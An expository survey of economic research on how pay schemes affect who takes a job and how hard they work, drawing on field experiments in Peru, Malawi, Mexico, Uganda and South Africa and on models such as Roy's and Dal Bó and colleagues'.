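# How incentive schemes select which kinds of agents take a job

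## How a pay scheme affects who takes a job and how hard they work

A pay scheme is the rule an employer uses to decide what each worker receives. It may be a fixed monthly wage, a sum for each item produced or a bonus for good results, and many jobs also offer the prospect of promotion. Changing the scheme can affect how hard the staff work. It can also change who the staff are, since people choose jobs partly for the pay. Economists who study pay try to measure these two effects separately, which is difficult.

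In August 2015, for example, Peru's government introduced wage bonuses for teachers on short contracts in rural primary schools. The bonus was larger in most places with fewer than 500 inhabitants, so *Teacher Compensation and Structural Inequality* (Bobba, Ederer and colleagues, 2021) compares schools in places just above and just below that size. Teachers in the places just below it earned about 13 per cent more, and their pupils scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics, a little under half the gap between Peru's urban and rural pupils.

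A minister with only those figures could tell that the money had worked, but not how. The better-paid schools may have hired better teachers, or they may have had the same kind of teacher as before, working harder for a better wage.

The *selection effect* is the part of the gain that comes from a change in who holds the job, and the *effort effect* is the part that comes from the same people working differently. Many economists call the effort effect the incentive effect. The nearest terms in writing on loans and insurance are adverse selection, where an offer attracts riskier customers, and moral hazard, where a contract weakens people's reasons to take care. If the gain in Peru was all selection, raising current teachers' pay would achieve nothing until some of them left and better ones filled the vacancies, but if it was all effort, the ministry has no reason to wait for vacancies.

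Bobba and colleagues knew which classes had a new teacher, so they could separate selection from effort. In classes with newly recruited teachers, the higher bonus was associated with a gain of 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics. In schools with no vacancy to fill, where existing teachers could also receive the bonus, the difference was close to zero. Teachers recruited with the higher bonus had also scored better on the national competency test, which they took before being hired. The researchers conclude that selection produced the whole gain. Selection does seem to be the main cause, but the estimate for schools without vacancies is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect on effort. The bonus also did not depend on results, so it gave teachers no direct reason to work harder once hired.

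### From the advertisement to the settled staff

A pay scheme can affect selection at several points: who applies (the *applicant pool*), whom the employer chooses from that pool (*screening*), who accepts the offer, and who stays in the job. A change at one point need not lead to a change at the next. For example, a better offer may enlarge the applicant pool but barely change the staff if the employer keeps choosing the same sort of person. A bonus scheme may change the staff over some years without affecting who applies, because people who never win the bonus gradually leave.

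For *The Role of Career and Wage Incentives in Labor Productivity*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) worked with a charity that was hiring census interviewers in rural Malawi. The charity approached 440 young men who had recently left secondary school, and 362 of them came to a first survey, where they received a job offer. Some received an offer built around a possible later career, and the others were offered a wage with a bonus. Of these men, 148 accepted and began training, and 137 went on to conduct interviews. The acceptance rates were almost the same, at 39.8 per cent for the career offer and 42.0 per cent for the wage offer. Offers with similar acceptance rates can still draw different people. All 11 trainees who failed the training, for instance, had come in through the career offer.

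A person's *outside option* is the best alternative they give up by taking a job. Outside options vary a lot, even among people who look alike on paper. Of the young men in Malawi, about 16 per cent were at a college or vocational school at the time of the survey, nearly 5 per cent had paid work in the formal sector, and some 60 per cent were looking for a job. A student gives up more by accepting the same job offer than a man with no other prospects does.

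Outside options explain why an improved offer changes the mix of applicants as well as their number. A person who applies only because the offer improved is a *marginal applicant*. When an employer raises pay, most people who would have applied at the old wage still apply, and marginal applicants join them. Whether the raise improves the staff therefore depends on what the marginal applicants are like and whether the employer hires them. There is some reason to expect them to be able, because able people tend to have good outside options. Economists have worked this out in formal models.

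### "In it for the money"

Public employers worry about workers' motivation as well as their ability. A nurse on a home visit or a teacher in a classroom does much of the job unobserved, so the employer depends on that person caring how it goes. Economists use the word *prosociality* for the weight a person gives to the welfare of those the job serves. A common test is the *dictator game*, in which a person divides a sum of money between themselves and others who have no say. The related idea of *public service motivation* is a person's disposition to serve the public interest, especially through public institutions, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The two overlap, but a person can have one without the other. A nurse, for example, may care a great deal about patients and be just as content to treat them in a private clinic.

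One fear about raising pay is that it draws the wrong marginal applicants. If a post pays badly, hardly anyone will want it except people who value the work for its own sake, so the low wage filters applicants by motive, and raising it removes the filter. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, note that policymakers often use this argument to keep rewards low. When Zambia was turning community health work into a civil service post, the health ministry's director of human resources asked the researchers about the future recruits: "Will they be connected to the community?" The worry is old. Cicero called ambition for public office a malady, though he granted that it seemed to afflict the greatest souls.

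The dispute is sharper over *performance pay*, which depends on measured results. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) describe both sides in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*. Critics expect such contracts to recruit people who are "in it for the money". Defenders expect them to recruit people who think they will do well in the classroom, since those people stand to earn more. Both claims are about selection, so giving existing staff a bonus and observing what they do cannot settle the dispute. Both sides could also be right, because the same applicant may be greedy and good at the job. How much the greed matters would then depend on how much of the job is not measured.

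### Why two employers with different pay are a poor comparison

Suppose one firm pays a fixed wage, another in the same trade pays by the piece, and workers at the second produce more. Piece rates may make people work harder, but they also give fast workers a reason to choose the second firm and slow workers a reason to avoid it. Some of the gap in output would therefore exist even if nobody changed pace in response to pay.

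Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, writes the problem as a sum. Let F be what a given worker would produce on a fixed wage and P what the same worker would produce on a piece rate. The gap between the average output of the people who chose the fixed wage and that of the people who chose the piece rate is then

Let F be a worker's output under a fixed wage and P the same worker's output under a piece rate. If workers choose their own scheme, the average output of those who chose the fixed wage minus the average output of those who chose the piece rate equals (average of F − P among those who chose the fixed wage) + (average P among those who chose the fixed wage − average P among those who chose the piece rate). The first term is the effect of the pay scheme on how much the same workers produce. The second is the effect of selection, since it compares the two groups'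 output under the same scheme.

The first bracket is the effort effect for the people on fixed wages, and the second is the selection effect. Both include what the fixed-wage workers would have produced on a piece rate, which is unknown because they were not paid that way. More data of the same kind would give a more precise total but leave the split between the two effects as uncertain as before.

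Comparing real firms adds another problem, because firms choose pay schemes to suit their work and so differ in equipment and management as well as in pay. Randomly assigning job advertisements to towns would solve this problem. It would still not separate a scheme's effect on who takes the job from its effect on how hard they work, since each group would work under the contract that had attracted it.

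### The two-stage design

The remedy is to separate the contract that attracts people from the contract they work under. In a *two-stage design*, researchers first vary the offer at random and let people respond. Once people have committed, the researchers either put everyone on the same terms or randomly assign the terms again.

An early and influential version came from lending. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) worked with a South African firm that mailed loan offers to some 58,000 former clients at randomly chosen interest rates. After a client applied and a loan officer approved the loan, a computer revealed the final rate, which for about two in five was lower than the rate in the letter. Some borrowers answered different offers but received the same final rate, so any difference in their repayment was due to selection. Others answered the same offer but received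 different final rates, and because only their loan terms differed, any difference in repayment came from behaviour. The researchers found strong evidence of the effect on behaviour and weaker evidence of selection.

In an invented example, an employer recruits some staff by advertising a fixed wage and others by advertising a bonus, then randomly assigns each recruit to one of the two pay schemes. The figures are units of output per worker.

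| | Works under a fixed wage | Works under a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited on a fixed wage | 10 | 14 |
| Recruited on a bonus | 11 | 15 |

Without the second lottery, the employer would see only the two cells in which people work under the contract they applied for, 10 and 15. The total gain from the bonus is 5. The cells in each column differ only in who was recruited, so the selection effect is 1 (11 − 10, or 15 − 14). The cells in each row differ only in the contract people work under, so the effort effect is 4 (14 − 10, or 15 − 11).

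Now suppose the critics are right, and the bonus attracts worse staff, who produce 7 under a fixed wage and 11 under a bonus. The bonus still adds 4 through effort, but worse recruitment takes away 3. An employer who sees only the two ordinary cells finds a gain of 1, from 10 to 11, and may decide that bonuses hardly matter. The sensible response might be to keep the bonus and screen applicants more carefully, which the employer is unlikely to think of from the total alone.

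The two effects add up exactly here because neither depends on the other, but in other cases they might. If the bottom right-hand figure in the table were 18, the people recruited on a bonus would respond to it by 7 and the others by 4, and the selection effect would be different under each working contract. This could plausibly happen because, as Karlan and Zinman point out, people choose an offer partly by how they expect to behave under it. A bonus may attract workers who are no more able than the rest but who know that they will work harder for one. In a two-stage design, this counts as selection, and the design cannot by itself separate it from selection on ability.

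The second stage also has to be a surprise, or people would choose with it in mind. But surprises can make workers resentful, and they may then slack for reasons unrelated to either contract. Experimenters therefore try to ensure that the change leaves nobody worse off. The South African lender only lowered its rates, and Leaver and colleagues added a retention bonus for new teachers in Rwanda. Researchers must also track departures, because selection starts again once people begin to leave under the new terms.

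Researchers can also separate these two effects by asking workers for the lowest pay they would accept. Guiteras and Jack (2018), in *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, did this with casual workers in rural Malawi, then set the actual piece rate at random. Workers with the same minimum could therefore receive different rates, and those with different minimums could receive the same rate. Higher piece rates raised output but, contrary to what one might reasonably expect, did not attract more productive workers. Among men, the average recruit at higher rates was less productive.

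The most recent experiment of this type also found that less productive workers were more willing to accept low fixed pay. Herbst recruited 3,030 people on Prolific, a website for short paid tasks, to type out sentences for five minutes. Nearly all of them could choose between three cents for each correct sentence and a fixed payment, which he set at random between the equivalent of $1.20 and $21 an hour. He then raised some of those who had accepted low fixed offers to $21 an hour. Among workers paid that rate, those who had accepted offers of $3 or less produced work worth $4.62 an hour, compared with $6.56 for those who had accepted offers of $10.80 or more. Fast typists could earn more than $3 an hour from the piece rate, so they had no reason to accept the lowest offers.

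Herbst estimates that a fixed wage lowered a worker's output by 8.74 per cent of the average, or about 61 cents an hour. Among people with the most generous offers, those who stayed on the piece rate produced $1.28 an hour more than those on the top fixed wage, a raw gap about twice the estimated effect on effort. An offer 10 per cent higher brought in a marginal worker whose output was higher by 1.90 per cent of the average. It raised the average among all fixed-wage workers by only half as much, because the newcomers joined a larger group who would have accepted anyway. The pattern held after he controlled for age, employment and experience on the site, so an employer who screened on those facts would have missed much of it. Five minutes of typing is very different from a career in teaching, and counting correct sentences doesn't measure motives.

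Researchers have asked much the same question about AI training, which strengthens some motivations in a system over others. Training scores what the system does, and different motivations can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour.

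## What economic models predict about who applies

A better offer changes the applicant pool by adding people who would not have applied under the old one, so predicting selection largely means predicting who those people are. Economists usually start from a 1951 article by A. D. Roy. He imagined a society whose members live by either hunting or fishing, and asked whether the best hunters would hunt and the best fishers would fish.

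The people who are best at a job may not be the ones who take it. Suppose Ada could earn 12 a week from hunting or 10 from fishing, while Ben could earn 4 from hunting or 6 from fishing. Ada is much better at fishing than Ben, but she hunts because it pays her more, and Ben fishes. Ada has an *absolute advantage* in both occupations because she could earn more than Ben in either, but Ben has a *comparative advantage* in fishing, where his potential earnings are closer to hers. Autor (2026) explains in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* that comparative advantage alone determines who takes which job in Roy's model.

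The usual version of the model assumes that skills, on a logarithmic scale, follow a bell curve. Let σF be the spread in what people would earn if everyone fished, σH the spread if everyone hunted, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then:

- the people who choose fishing are better at it than the average person if σF/σH > ρ;
- the people who choose hunting are better at it than the average person if σH/σF > ρ.

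Unless the spreads are equal, one of these ratios is above 1 and so exceeds the correlation, which can't be above 1. At least one occupation therefore attracts people who are better than average at it, but the other may not. For example, if earnings vary half as much in fishing as in hunting, the ratio for fishing is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, those who fish will be worse at fishing, on average, than the population as a whole.

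A government post with a fixed wage is an extreme case of an occupation in which skill has little effect on earnings. An able person earns the same there as anyone else and could earn a good deal more elsewhere.

Autor also considers an occupation that starts to pay more for its skill. If it already attracts people of above-average skill, the newcomers are less skilled than those already there, and the average skill in the occupation falls. If it attracts people of below-average skill, the newcomers raise the average. Higher pay should therefore improve the applicants for a fixed-wage post, but not necessarily for other kinds of job.

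Roy was mainly interested in inequality. *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1990) shows that, under his assumptions, earnings are less unequal when people choose their own occupations than when they are assigned at random. The hunters and fishers in his model care only about income, but public employers also worry about applicants' motives.

### Low pay as a filter

If low pay filters applicants by motive, a charity that raises its pay may pay more for a worse manager. According to *The Moral High Ground* (2007), a study of directors of Canadian nonprofits, Handy and Katz argued in *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations: Getting More by Paying Less?* (1998) that lower money wages can be part of a package that leads committed managers to select themselves. Delfgaauw and Dur (2004), in *Incentives and Workers' Motivation in the Public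 Sector*, describe a similar result from another of their models. An employer who posts a higher wage is more likely to fill the vacancy, but the expected quality of the recruit falls because less motivated people apply too.

Low pay works as a filter only if taking the job involves a real sacrifice. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (2020) uses tax records to follow workers who change employers. The average nonprofit worker earns 5.5 per cent less than the average worker at a for-profit firm, but differences between the workers themselves account for 80 per cent of the gap. The rest, about 1.1 per cent of pay, is the penalty for working at a nonprofit, and it seems too small to deter many selfish applicants. The penalty is much larger in classic charities than in "commercial" nonprofits, so Handy and Katz's argument is more plausible for charities.

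Delfgaauw and Dur's main model adds lazy workers, who dislike effort more than regular workers do. Dedicated workers partly enjoy effort if the job is a public one. When a public agency cannot verify effort, lazy workers find its jobs very attractive because they can collect the wage and do little. The agency may be unable to keep them out even if it wants only dedicated workers.

When the agency can verify effort and wants to keep costs down, it hires dedicated workers first and, if it needs more staff, prefers lazy workers to regular ones. It cannot tell the types apart, so it has to offer two contracts and let people choose. The contract for lazy workers asks for little effort and pays little. Dedicated workers find it less tempting than a contract meant for regular workers, so the agency can pay dedicated workers less without them choosing the other contract.

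Delfgaauw and Dur offer some evidence from a long-running survey of people who graduated from high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Among those who began in the private sector and ended in the public sector, 50.0 per cent agreed that they were "lazy at times", compared with 39.9 per cent of those who moved the other way. This fits the model, though it relies on self-descriptions. Among people whose first and last jobs were in the same sector, 46 per cent agreed, whether that sector was public or private, so the survey is not evidence that public employees are lazier on the whole.

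Francois (2000), in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*, is more concerned with effort. Employees who care about a social service will work hard to provide it, and Francois sets out conditions under which a government bureaucracy gets more of this effort than a private firm would. The argument requires that no owner keeps the organisation's surplus. A bureaucracy that relies on goodwill can do without strong bonuses, but it would presumably also suffer more if higher pay attracted people who don't care about the service.

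The economist Canice Prendergast questions the assumption in both arguments that employers always want more motivated staff. In his model, which Delfgaauw and Dur summarise, officials differ in how much they care about their clients. A health service does best with staff who care a great deal about patients. A police force may do better with officers who are somewhat biased against suspects, because the government and the "client" want different things. If the employer can't observe these attitudes, the job is likely to attract both the people it most wants and the people it least wants, since the latter have the most to gain from bending its policy.

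Besley and Ghatak (2005; also summarised by Delfgaauw and Dur) make motivation depend on the match between a worker and an organisation's mission. Their workers have limited liability, meaning roughly that an employer can reward good results but cannot fine people for bad ones, so motivating them through pay is expensive. A worker who shares the mission needs a smaller bonus, so a good match partly replaces strong incentives. For example, a teacher who would work devotedly in a religious school might be ordinary in a secular one. A school that makes its mission plain may therefore attract suitable applicants without changing its pay.

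### Ability and motivation in one model

In Delfgaauw and Dur's model, a person's outside option is unrelated to their quality. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) point out in *Strengthening State Capabilities* that their own model, built to study a recruitment drive by Mexico's federal government, differs in this respect. In their model, more able people have better outside options, so higher pay can attract more able applicants as well as lower applicants' average motivation.

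Each person has a market value v, which is what they can expect to get elsewhere, and a public service motivation p, which is the extra satisfaction they would get from holding a public job. If the post pays w, it is worth w + p to them. In the simplest version, a person expects to gain by applying if

v ≤ w + p.

The full model adds a cost of attending the interview, and some luck that raises or lowers the outside option before the offer arrives. These move the cut-off, but the decision to apply still depends only on w + p − v. Dal Bó and colleagues then prove a proposition in three parts:

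- (a) A higher wage increases the number of applicants and their average market value.
- (b) If p and v are independent in the population, a higher wage lowers the applicants' average public service motivation.
- (c) If v rises with p, a higher wage raises the applicants' average public service motivation.

Where v and p are related, the proposition requires that v rise more than one for one with p.

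In an invented population that illustrates the independent case, v is 3, 5, 7 or 9 and p is 0, 2 or 4, with all twelve combinations equally common. The table gives the values of p among those who apply.

| Market value v | Applicants' p at a wage of 3 | Applicants' p at a wage of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 2, 4 |
| 9 | nobody applies | 4 |

Raising the wage from 3 to 5 increases the number of applicants from 6 to 9. Their average market value rises from 4.33 to 5.22, and their average motivation falls from 2.67 to 2.44. The three who apply only at the higher wage, written as (v, p), are (5, 0), (7, 2) and (9, 4). With an average market value of 7 and an average motivation of 2, they are considerably more able than the original six and somewhat less motivated.

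Critics of high pay are right that, at any given level of ability, a better-paid job attracts people who care less about it. Someone with a market value of 7 needs a motivation of at least 4 to take the job at a wage of 3, but only 2 at a wage of 5.

If market value v rises with motivation p so that v = 2 + 2p, and p can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the four kinds of people, written as (v, p), are (2, 0), (4, 1), (6, 2) and (8, 3). At a wage of 3, the first two apply, with an average market value of 3 and an average motivation of 0.5. At a wage of 4, the person with (6, 2) also applies, and the averages rise to 4 and 1, so higher pay improves the pool in both respects.

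The more-than-one-for-one condition determines who finds the job hardest to accept. In this population, an extra unit of motivation adds 1 to the appeal of the public job and 2 to the value of the outside option, so the most motivated people give up the most by applying, and low pay keeps them out. Suppose instead that v = 4 + p/2, so that market value rises only half as fast as motivation. At a wage of 3, only people with a motivation of 2 or 3 apply. At a wage of 4, everyone applies, so average market value falls from 5.25 to 4.75 and average motivation falls from 2.5 to 1.5. Higher pay would then make the pool worse in both respects, so even part (a) depends on the condition when v and p rise together.

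It isn't obvious which population is realistic. Conscientious people may be both devoted public servants and valuable to private firms, which would make v rise with p. But there is no particular reason for v to rise faster than one for one. Dal Bó and colleagues present the positive correlation as a contrast to help interpret their data, in which the higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on both counts.

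Looking at the applicants at a single wage would not settle the question either. In the first example, market value and motivation are unrelated in the population but positively correlated among applicants at a wage of 3. Average motivation is 2 among applicants with a market value of 3, and it rises to 3 and then 4 in the next two rows. The decision to apply produces this whole pattern, but an employer who saw it might conclude that talent and public spirit go together. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to vary the wage and see whether average motivation rises or falls.

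The model also assumes that everybody has the same chance of getting the job. Dal Bó and colleagues note that if people think their chances depend on their ability, stranger patterns are possible, such as very weak and very strong candidates applying while those in between stay away. Applicants may also treat the wage as a signal of what the job is like, a possibility they discuss in an appendix.

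A higher wage can improve the applicant pool without helping the employer fill more posts, because the share of offers accepted can rise or fall. The higher wage makes people who would have applied anyway more likely to accept, but it also attracts applicants with better outside options, who are less likely to accept.

### Why the ablest applicants may also be the most prosocial

Ashraf and colleagues built their model of the Zambian health job around the pattern in the first example. They assume that ability and prosociality are independent in the population, partly to show that people's choices can link the two among the ablest applicants. They also assume that ability earns a higher return outside the job than in it. This seems reasonable for rural Zambia, where the main alternative was self-employment in farming or small trade. Farmers and traders earn more when they are good at their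 work, while the health workers' pay did not depend on performance.

These assumptions imply an application frontier, a line that separates the people who apply from those who do not. It slopes upwards because people with more to gain elsewhere apply only if they care more about the community. At the top of the ability range, only those who care most apply. Better material benefits move the frontier outwards and attract even abler people, who must also be highly prosocial.

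In the first example, the ablest applicant is (7, 4) at a wage of 3 and (9, 4) at a wage of 5. By paying the higher wage, an employer who hires the ablest person gains 2 in market value and loses no motivation. An employer with several posts can also gain market value without losing motivation. If it has six posts, it has to hire everyone who applies at a wage of 3. At a wage of 5 it can choose the six ablest of the nine applicants, which raises the average market value of its hires from 4.33 to 6.33 and leaves their average motivation at 2.67.

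An employer who picks applicants at random gets the average of the pool, so after the raise its hires average 0.89 more in market value and 0.22 less in motivation. Whether this harms the service depends on the work. In the simplest illustration from Ashraf and colleagues, a health worker's output is their ability plus a multiple of their prosociality, because able people produce more for the same effort and prosocial people make more effort. If output in the invented example works the same way, random hiring after the raise harms the service only when a unit of motivation adds more than four times as much to output as a unit of market value.

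The ablest applicants are the most prosocial only as long as the job pays them less than they could earn elsewhere, so a modest raise preserves this pattern but a very large one removes it. At a wage of 7, people with a market value of 9 apply only if their motivation is 2 or 4. At a wage of 9, everyone applies, and the ablest applicants have an average motivation of 2, the same as the population.

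Unlike Dal Bó and colleagues, Ashraf and colleagues let the chance of being hired depend on the applicant. Applying takes effort, and people of low ability are unlikely to be hired, so only the more prosocial among them apply. Ability and prosociality are therefore negatively correlated among the weakest applicants, the reverse of the pattern among the strongest. Better benefits also attract stronger competitors, which may discourage weak candidates from applying. An improved offer can therefore change who applies without increasing the number of applicants.

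### When pay depends on results

A higher wage is worth the same to everyone who takes the job, but a bonus for results is worth more to those who expect to earn it. For their experiment in Rwanda, Leaver and colleagues wrote down a model in which a newly trained teacher chooses between teaching and a job elsewhere. If the teacher receives pay w and makes effort e, the payoffs are

teaching: w − (e² − te)

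another job: w − e²

Effort e lowers a worker's payoff by e² in either job, but a teacher with intrinsic motivation t also gains te in satisfaction. Measured performance is eθ plus random noise, where θ is ability. Teachers know their own t and θ, but the employer observes neither when hiring. On a fixed wage, a teacher does best by choosing e = t/2, so someone with no intrinsic motivation makes no effort.

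The Rwandan scheme was a tournament that paid a bonus to the top 20 per cent of teachers in a district, and the model represents it as a bonus for passing a threshold. The mathematics is easier with a simplification, a linear bonus that pays b for each unit of measured performance. The teacher then chooses e to maximise base pay + bθe − e² + te, and the best choice is

e = (t + bθ)/2.

This simplification loses little. Leaver and colleagues assume that the noise is spread evenly over a range, so each extra unit of performance raises the chance of passing the threshold by the same amount. As long as winning is neither certain nor impossible, their formula for effort has the same form, with b equal to the bonus divided by the width of that range.

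At the best level of effort, the teacher's payoff is base pay + (t + bθ)²/4. Without the bonus it would be base pay + t²/4. The gain from the bonus is therefore

bθt/2 + b²θ²/4.

Other things being equal, teachers gain more from performance pay the more able and intrinsically motivated they are. An able teacher gets more measured performance, and so more money, from the same effort. A motivated teacher would work hard anyway and now receives extra pay for it. Everyone in the model values money equally, so it doesn't include the recruits critics describe as "in it for the money." If some people in the model cared more about money, they would also have more to gain from a bonus.

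A school offering a bonus will not necessarily attract better applicants than one offering a fixed wage, because the result depends on what the same people could earn elsewhere. In another invented example, one school offers a fixed wage of 3.5, and another offers base pay of 1 plus a bonus of 1 for each unit of performance. Each person has an ability of 1, 2 or 3 and an intrinsic motivation of 0 or 2. The last column gives the payoff from an outside job that pays only for performance, at 2 per unit.

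| Ability θ | Motivation t | Fixed wage | Bonus contract | Outside job paid by results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.50 | 7.25 | 9.00 |

If each school competes only with the outside job, the same three kinds of people apply to both schools, namely the two with an ability of 1 and the motivated one with an ability of 2. The bonus contract is worth 2.75 more than the fixed wage to the ablest motivated teacher, but that teacher still takes the outside job because it rewards ability even more.

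Now suppose the only alternative is a job worth 4 to everybody. The fixed wage attracts all three motivated teachers, whose average ability is 2. The bonus contract attracts only the two abler ones, whose average ability is 2.5. With the same two contracts, performance pay improves the pool in this labour market by deterring the least able motivated teacher, but makes no difference in the other.

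Leaver and colleagues give a numerical example in which the outside job pays a large sum for good performance. Both teaching contracts attract people who are more motivated and less able than average, but the bonus contract loses fewer able people. Its applicants have higher expected ability and motivation than applicants for the fixed wage. The experiment did not confirm the prediction about motivation, as teachers recruited with the bonus gave away less in a dictator game. Other assumptions about pay and talent could have produced different predictions, and the researchers used the model to choose what to measure without committing to a direction.

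## Field experiments on advertised pay in Mexico and Uganda

An employer can test whether better pay attracts less motivated applicants by advertising the same job at different rates in randomly chosen places and comparing who applies. Mexico's federal government did this in 2011, and the charity BRAC did something similar in Uganda in 2012. In Mexico, higher advertised pay attracted applicants who were more able and, by their own account, slightly more public-spirited, but in Uganda it discouraged some of the most public-spirited candidates.

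### Mexico: one job at two salaries

The Mexican jobs were in a new programme to strengthen the federal government's presence in 167 of the country's most deprived municipalities, many of them troubled by drug violence. The programme was to hire 350 community development agents, who would find out where public services were failing and work with local authorities to improve them.

The Mexican program advertised jobs through schools in 106 towns and villages. Sixty-five of these sites, chosen at random, offered 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, and the other 41 offered 3,750. Dal Bó and colleagues wanted to stop applicants from switching to better-paid sites, so every school in a town offered the same salary, and telephone operators asked callers where they had seen the advertisement before telling them the pay. Otherwise, even a tiny difference in pay might have emptied the low-wage sites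 and made pay seem to matter far more than it does.

In all, 2,254 people sat a three-hour exam. It included a questionnaire on public service motivation, hypothetical games about sharing money, and the Raven test, in which people pick the missing piece of a visual pattern. The table compares applicants at the two kinds of site.

| Applicants' characteristics | Average at 3,750 pesos | Difference at 5,000 pesos |
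|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay in previous job | 3,480 pesos | +819 pesos |
| Had work experience | 45.9% | +16.7 points |
| Raven test, out of 12 | 8.49 | +0.51 |
| Public service motivation index | 0 | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Gift in a hypothetical dictator game, out of 50 pesos | 23.5 pesos | no clear change |
| Volunteered in the past year | 71.0% | no clear change |
| Did charity work in the past year | 60.5% | −9.6 points |

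The low-wage sites attracted about 18 applicants each. The high-wage sites attracted 26 per cent more, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in who applied is much clearer. High-wage sites averaged roughly twice as many applicants who had earned more than 5,500 pesos in their last job. Their applicants also scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the Raven test on average, partly because fewer low scorers applied. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that weaker candidates may have stayed away because they expected tougher competition for the better-paid job.

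The evidence on motivation is weaker. The rise in the questionnaire index is small, and it is only suggestive after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. Applicants at the high-wage sites expressed a stronger belief in social justice, but fewer of them had done charity work. Neither measure of integrity changed. These were whether applicants agreed that laws are meant to be broken, and how likely they thought a neighbour, a police officer or a stranger would be to return a lost wallet.

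Dal Bó and colleagues cautiously conclude that higher pay did not harm public service motivation. Ability and motivation both rose, which fits the case in their model where market value rises faster than motivation. The experiment can't show how pay affects motivation among equally able people, because higher pay changed both the ability and the motivation of the applicant pool.

### Can job applicants' answers be trusted?

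People who want a job have a reason to present themselves well, and the programme didn't tell applicants whether their answers would affect their chances. Dal Bó and colleagues give four reasons to trust the answers:

- Applicants signed an honour code, which should have made lying less comfortable.
- They gave contact details for previous employers, so they knew that someone might check.
- Personnel psychologists and firms use the same kinds of measure, partly to make real hiring decisions.
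- The correlations in the data do not suggest that people inflated their past salaries, adjusted their stated attitudes or tried harder on the Raven test when the pay was better.

The second reason is more convincing for past salaries than for compassion, which no former employer can verify. But exaggeration would bias the comparison only if applicants exaggerated more at one salary than at the other. They might have done so at the higher salary, since a better-paid job gives people more reason to exaggerate, and abler applicants may be better at guessing what a recruiter wants to read. The fall in charity work is some evidence against this, because applicants who wanted to impress could easily have claimed to do it. The fall is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the higher salary attracted more public-spirited applicants.

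The experiment did not examine whether applicants who seemed more capable performed better once hired, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The results therefore show that a higher salary attracted applicants who seemed more capable, but not whether the municipalities got better services.

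### How many posts the higher salary filled

The programme excluded 379 people with low Raven scores and then chose at random whom to offer each job, within groups defined by region, advertised salary and test score. At 3,750 pesos, 42.9 per cent of those selected took the job, and the higher salary raised this by 15.1 percentage points. Few people refused at either salary. Most of the gain came because operators, three or four weeks after the exam, managed to reach more of the candidates selected at the higher salary. Some of the rest may have stopped answering because they had found work or lost interest.

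The higher salary increased acceptance most for postings far from candidates' homes. Among candidates the operators reached, an extra 10 kilometres between home and the posting reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower salary and hardly at all at the higher one.

Economists summarise results like these with the *elasticity of labour supply*, which here is the percentage increase in recruits divided by the percentage increase in pay. The salary difference was 33 per cent. Applications rose by 26.3 per cent, which gives an elasticity of 0.80, and the acceptance rate rose by 35.2 per cent, which gives 1.07. The higher acceptance rate also applies to the extra applicants, so the total is

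0.80 + 1.07 + (0.80 × 1.07 × 0.33) = 2.15.

An elasticity of about 2 means that an employer can pay somewhat less than its rivals and still recruit, an advantage economists call monopsony power. If workers always moved to whichever employer paid slightly more, the elasticity would be infinite.

The elasticity estimate is uncertain because the rise in applications may be due to chance. Without that rise, it would be 1.07. Dal Bó and colleagues also expect the elasticity to shrink if competing employers raise pay too.

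Herbst, whose typing experiment dates from 2026, points out that experiments advertising different wages measure a job's appeal relative to people's other options, which probably include similar salaried jobs. Such experiments are therefore likely to overstate how readily people would move into fixed-wage work in general, and they miss people who would accept less than the market rate. The Mexican elasticity is more useful to a government with vacancies to fill than to someone studying the whole labour market.

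### Uganda: three descriptions of the same pay

In 2012, BRAC, one of the world's largest non-governmental organisations, was bringing its health programme to new parts of rural Uganda. Its health promoters, all women, visit households in their own villages to give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. They also sell soap, salt, cooking oil and simple medicines, and keep a margin on these sales instead of receiving a wage. A BRAC survey found that they earned between 7,000 and 200,000 shillings a month, averaging 30,000.

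This wide range made it possible to change what candidates expected to earn without changing the pay itself. Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, describes how BRAC used three leaflets that were identical except for one line, which was true in each version. The line gave promoters' monthly earnings as "up to" 200,000 shillings in the high-pay leaflet, "an average of" 30,000 in the medium-pay leaflet, and "at least" 7,000 in the low-pay leaflet.

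As in a two-stage design, people recruited with different offers then worked on the same terms. But many women who answered the high-pay leaflet earned less than they had hoped, so differences between the groups in how long recruits stayed could reflect disappointment as well as selection.

Deserranno ran two separate experiments with these leaflets, because asking people what they think of a job may affect whether they apply. In the *information experiment*, 6,845 women in 231 villages each saw one of the leaflets, chosen at random. Half then estimated what promoters earn, and the other half described the job, for example by dividing 12 beans among cards that stood for its tasks. Compared with the low-pay leaflet, the high-pay one raised expected hourly earnings by 30 per cent and the medium-pay one by 8 per cent.

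The high-pay leaflet also changed what women thought the job was for. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that 40.3 per cent of those who saw the low-pay leaflet thought promoters put private goals, such as earning money, ahead of improving the community's health. The high-pay leaflet raised this share by 6.9 percentage points. Women who saw it expected promoters to spend about 10 per cent more of their time selling. Their views of the working hours, task difficulty and their own ability did not change. The medium-pay leaflet had no clear effect on beliefs about the purpose of the job.

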